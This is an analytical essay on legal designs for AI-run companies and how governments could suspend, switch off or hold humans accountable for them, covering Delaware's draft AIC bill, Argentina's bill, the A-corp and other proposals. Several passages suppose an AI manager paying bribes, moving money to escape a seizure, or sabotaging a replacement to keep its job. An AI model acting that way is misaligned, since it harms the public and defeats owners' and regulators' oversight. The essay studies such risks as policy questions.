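The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the AIC, and a single owner, either a person or a Delaware company, would own all of it. The example company has more than one shareholder, so it could use the new form only for a subsidiary. Its shareholders would own an ordinary corporation, which would own the AIC.

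AICs could operate only in a supervised trial. Each would have up to 24 months to test its business and could deal only with organisations. The applicant must explain how it would stop unauthorised activity by the AI agent and who would then meet obligations to customers. It must also swear that it is technically able to switch the agent off. Before doing business with customers, the AIC must warn them that the trial is temporary and that officials may end it early. An owner whose company had repeatedly given this warning would have trouble claiming that a suspension was a surprise.

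The AIC pays its own debts, and its owner is generally not liable for what the AI agent does if the company holds enough capital, including a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The owner loses this protection by using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or by knowingly or carelessly letting it act outside its stated purpose. The corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that it is meant to protect owners from liability for the AI's actions. Its supporters argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal form gives victims a defined entity from which to claim damages. Both are right, but the company might have little more than the minimum capital to pay a large claim.

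Courts have not settled what a company knows when an AI manages it. Under one clause of the draft, a court would presume that an AIC knows every fact its AI agent holds or can derive from its abilities and training. An AIC would therefore struggle to plead ignorance of a bribe its manager had paid. A federal judge in a forfeiture case wouldn't have to adopt Delaware's presumption, but prosecutors would cite it.

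### Suspension without a court appeal

Delaware's Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary appoints, could end a trial by suspending the owner's permission at once and ordering the AIC dissolved. The official would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the owner had broken the rules or was about to. The grounds include conduct "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents", which could cover almost anything.

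The owner could appeal to a committee of ten voting members, chaired by the Secretary. The Delaware General Assembly draft sets no deadline for this appeal, guarantees no live hearing and allows no further appeal to a court. This process is close to the discretionary off-switch that *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* says states in general have. Under a slower route in the draft, the Attorney General, the Secretary or a creditor can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC for cause, and the judge can choose a milder remedy.

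A federal court could still consider whether the fast route violates due process. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), Ohio had given a school security guard a protected job, but its law offered him no hearing before his dismissal. The Supreme Court held that a state can't create a property right and then decide for itself what procedure is enough to take it away. Delaware would argue that a temporary permit isn't a property right if officials can cancel it on such broad grounds.

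Only the owner could start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. Zeberkiewicz has spoken of AI agents filing lawsuits, but under this rule an AI manager could not challenge its suspension on its own. The pension funds would be one step further from the AIC than they are now, because they would own shares in its parent company and not in the AIC itself.

The draft makes it easy to remove an AI manager, but an AIC can't operate for long without one. If an AIC loses its manager, the owner has to appoint another AI agent within 30 days and run the company until then. A court can dissolve an AIC that goes longer without an AI manager. Officials who wanted humans in charge permanently would need the owner to move the business into an ordinary company.

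Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, points out that many of the records companies give to regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. This secrecy would hide problems from the public, and it might also help owners in court, because a similar promise of confidentiality gave Monsanto its takings claim.

Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced the proposal in the General Assembly, although Markovic reports that it has cleared a legislative subcommittee. It would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax. On October 26 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer requesting documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer's party lost the House in November,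 so his inquiry may end with this Congress.

### Argentina's promoter

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on May 29, 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). Each company would still need a human representative, and a promoter with unlimited liability, so creditors could pursue the promoter's personal wealth.

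A promoter with unlimited liability could lose a house over a mistake by the AI manager, and so has good reason to cooperate when officials threaten a large fine. The owner of a Delaware company can resist for longer because the owner risks mainly the money already in the company. But unlimited liability would also discourage careful people with money from becoming promoters.

The bill would replace Argentina's 1972 companies law. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports objections over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill stalled, and the governing party revived it in a Senate committee on August 11 (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reported that specialists had given the committee conflicting views.

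### Assets or an accountable human

Academic proposals differ over whether to control an AI-run company through its money or through a person. *How to Count AIs* proposes controlling it through money. In the proposed company, called an A-corp, an identifiable human owner gives the AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager can pass limited powers to other AI systems. A payment or contract made without the certificate has no legal effect on the company. An AI manager needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, so a court that can take these away can deter it from breaking the law, even though nobody can imprison it. The human owners can also wind the company up.

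This should work well for fines. An AI manager that expected a bribe to lead to a $30 million fine might decide not to pay it. But one that expected to lose the whole company would have little to fear from a further offence and a strong reason to move the money before the seizure. The A-corp also leaves in place everyone who could resist a seizure, since the company can litigate in its own name and its human owners keep their property rights.

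Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware's plan would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. Under their proposed rule, as Markovic describes it, a company could not hold a charter or do business in a jurisdiction unless a named person truly controlled it and answered for its conduct. They also want a registry that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, and a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read.

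The company would keep its rights to notice, a hearing and compensation, but a judge could give orders to an accountable human. If the example company ignored an order to hand over its passwords, the judge could jail that person for contempt. The person could also give evidence, and readable records would reduce the risk of a mistaken freeze. The founder reads no reports and would have to start reading them to fill this role.

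The A-corp proposal rests on the concern that human accountability under this approach will weaken as AI agents work for longer with less monitoring. Real control might also be expensive. If the accountable human had to review every important decision, the company could lose part of the $14 billion that the AI manager adds.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) suggests a compromise in which an AI-run operating company with a fixed purpose is placed inside a holding company that humans control. A pilot using European limited companies is under development. Officials could suspend the operating company while the holding company's directors argued the case.

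| Design | Who could resist a seizure | Officials' main lever |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's AIC | The single owner | Immediate suspension, with no appeal to a court |
| Argentina's automated company | The promoter and the human representative | The promoter's personal wealth |
| A-corp | The human owners and the company itself | The company's money and computing power |
| Hoel and Aguirre's rule | The owners and the accountable human | Court orders, backed by jail |

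### Four clauses for the example company

None of these designs fully settles what should happen to a healthy company worth $20 billion. Four clauses would cover most of the disputes the example company could have with a government:

1. Suspension: a regulator with written evidence of specific misconduct may stop the AI manager from copying itself, hiring lobbyists or moving more than $1 million at a time. A judge hears the company within 14 days, and nobody may delete the AI manager before the judge rules.
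2. Replacement: the company names a substitute manager, lets it run the business for one week a year, and hands over to it within 24 hours if a judge orders this.
3. Customers: the company keeps 60 days of running costs in a trust that can pay only for serving customers.
4. Price: if the state buys the company, it pays the average market value over the 90 days before it announced its interest. If it permanently removes the AI manager without proving misconduct, it pays half of the owners' loss.

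The suspension clause lets the state act quickly, and the company gets a hearing five weeks sooner than it would get a ruling on hardship release. In the meantime, the AI manager can still set prices and answer customers. Owners would object that officials could use the clause to harass a company they disliked, so its requirement of specific evidence is essential.

The yearly test of the substitute AI would show roughly how much the owners stand to lose. If the company would still be worth $16 billion under the substitute, the amount in dispute would fall from $14 billion to $4 billion. Someone other than the AI manager would have to run the test, since the manager could keep its job by making the substitute look bad.

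The company takes in $3 billion a year from customers and earns a profit of $1 billion, so its costs are about $2 billion and the trust would need about $330 million. If lawyers set up the trust properly, the money would no longer belong to the company. Prosecutors who froze the company's accounts would have trouble reaching it, and the AI manager couldn't spend it on a legal battle. This clause would do the most to weaken political resistance, because it would keep customers served.

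The price clause is the hardest to get right. A state might prefer to fix the price at $6 billion, the company's value without the AI manager, but a court that applied *Koontz* could find that disproportionate. If investors saw a 10% chance of a purchase at that price, the company's market value would also fall in advance, to about $18.6 billion. Alternatively, the owners could name their own price each year and pay a small levy on it, and the state would have the right to buy at that price. This adapts an idea the economist Arnold Harberger proposed for land taxes in the 1960s. With a levy of 0.1%, owners who named $20 billion would pay $20 million a year.

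Owners would also want to know that the state would keep its promises. Delaware's draft lets legislators change the rules for every existing AIC. States began reserving this power after *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), in which the Supreme Court treated a charter as a contract that a state couldn't change on its own. The owners would be safer with a separate signed contract. In the 1980s, regulators promised certain accounting rules to healthy savings associations that took over failing ones. Congress later changed those rules, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract.

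### Companies chartered elsewhere

The example company could avoid all four clauses by remaining an ordinary corporation with human directors. Its shareholders already have limited liability. *How to Count AIs* accepts that voluntary adoption of A-corps would not be enough. A state that wanted these conditions to work would have to impose them on any company that an AI system manages in practice, whatever its legal form.

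Founders could also form a new company as a decentralised autonomous organisation in the Marshall Islands or Wyoming. American courts generally settle disputes between a company and its owners under the law of the place that chartered it, so Delaware couldn't insert its own clauses into a Wyoming company's charter. Delaware could, however, require a licence from companies that do business there. Hoel and Aguirre's rule likewise covers companies "operating" in a jurisdiction, but they admit they haven't worked out how far a government could restrict companies formed elsewhere.

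One proposal is to enforce the conditions through banks. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could tell banks to refuse companies with no accountable human. The example company would have to comply, because it has listed shares and 50,000 customers who pay by bank transfer. A small company that sold software and took payment in cryptocurrency might be unaffected. The conditions would therefore work best on companies that are already fairly easy to find and sue.

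### People paid to be accountable

Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The problem predates AI. In the late 1990s, the roughly 575 residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships between them.

Unlimited liability doesn't solve the problem of figureheads, because someone with $200,000 in savings can pay less than 1% of a $30 million claim and might still accept the risk for $100,000 a year. A government could require insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to check whether the person really controlled anything.

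In some countries, a person can be a company officer without holding the title. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the Australian definition, which includes anyone who takes part in a corporation's decisions or can significantly affect its finances. This covers a human who hides behind a figurehead, but it doesn't help when the real decision-maker is an AI manager, because an AI isn't a person in law.

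An unannounced practical test twice a year would be more useful. An inspector could have the accountable human explain the company's five largest recent decisions, block a payment and switch the AI manager off for an hour. A figurehead would fail because they couldn't explain the decisions. The example company's directors might fail too, and would then have to learn the business or hire someone who knew it.

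### States that live on charter fees

A state that earns money from charters may be reluctant to enforce their conditions. The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter, says Delaware earns more than $2 billion a year from company registrations, and asks whether this income will lead legislators to make the AIC permanent before courts have tested it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the official who would run the programme set out the plan with the founder of the firm building it.

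The draft charges every AIC a flat $1,000 a year. Delaware would need 20,000 of them to raise its registration income by 1%. The example company's subsidiary would pay the same as an empty shell, so the state would lose almost nothing by suspending it. The fee gives Delaware a reason to register as many AICs as possible, which should worry anyone who takes Hoel and Aguirre's scenario seriously. However, the minimum capital rule would limit the number of shells.

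Delaware would lose more if strict enforcement drove ordinary companies away. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. Another state could attract AI-run companies by promising not to suspend them. Congress could prevent this by attaching the conditions to something companies need wherever they are chartered, as it did with deposit insurance for banks. For an AI-run company, the obvious candidates are bank accounts and large amounts of computing power.
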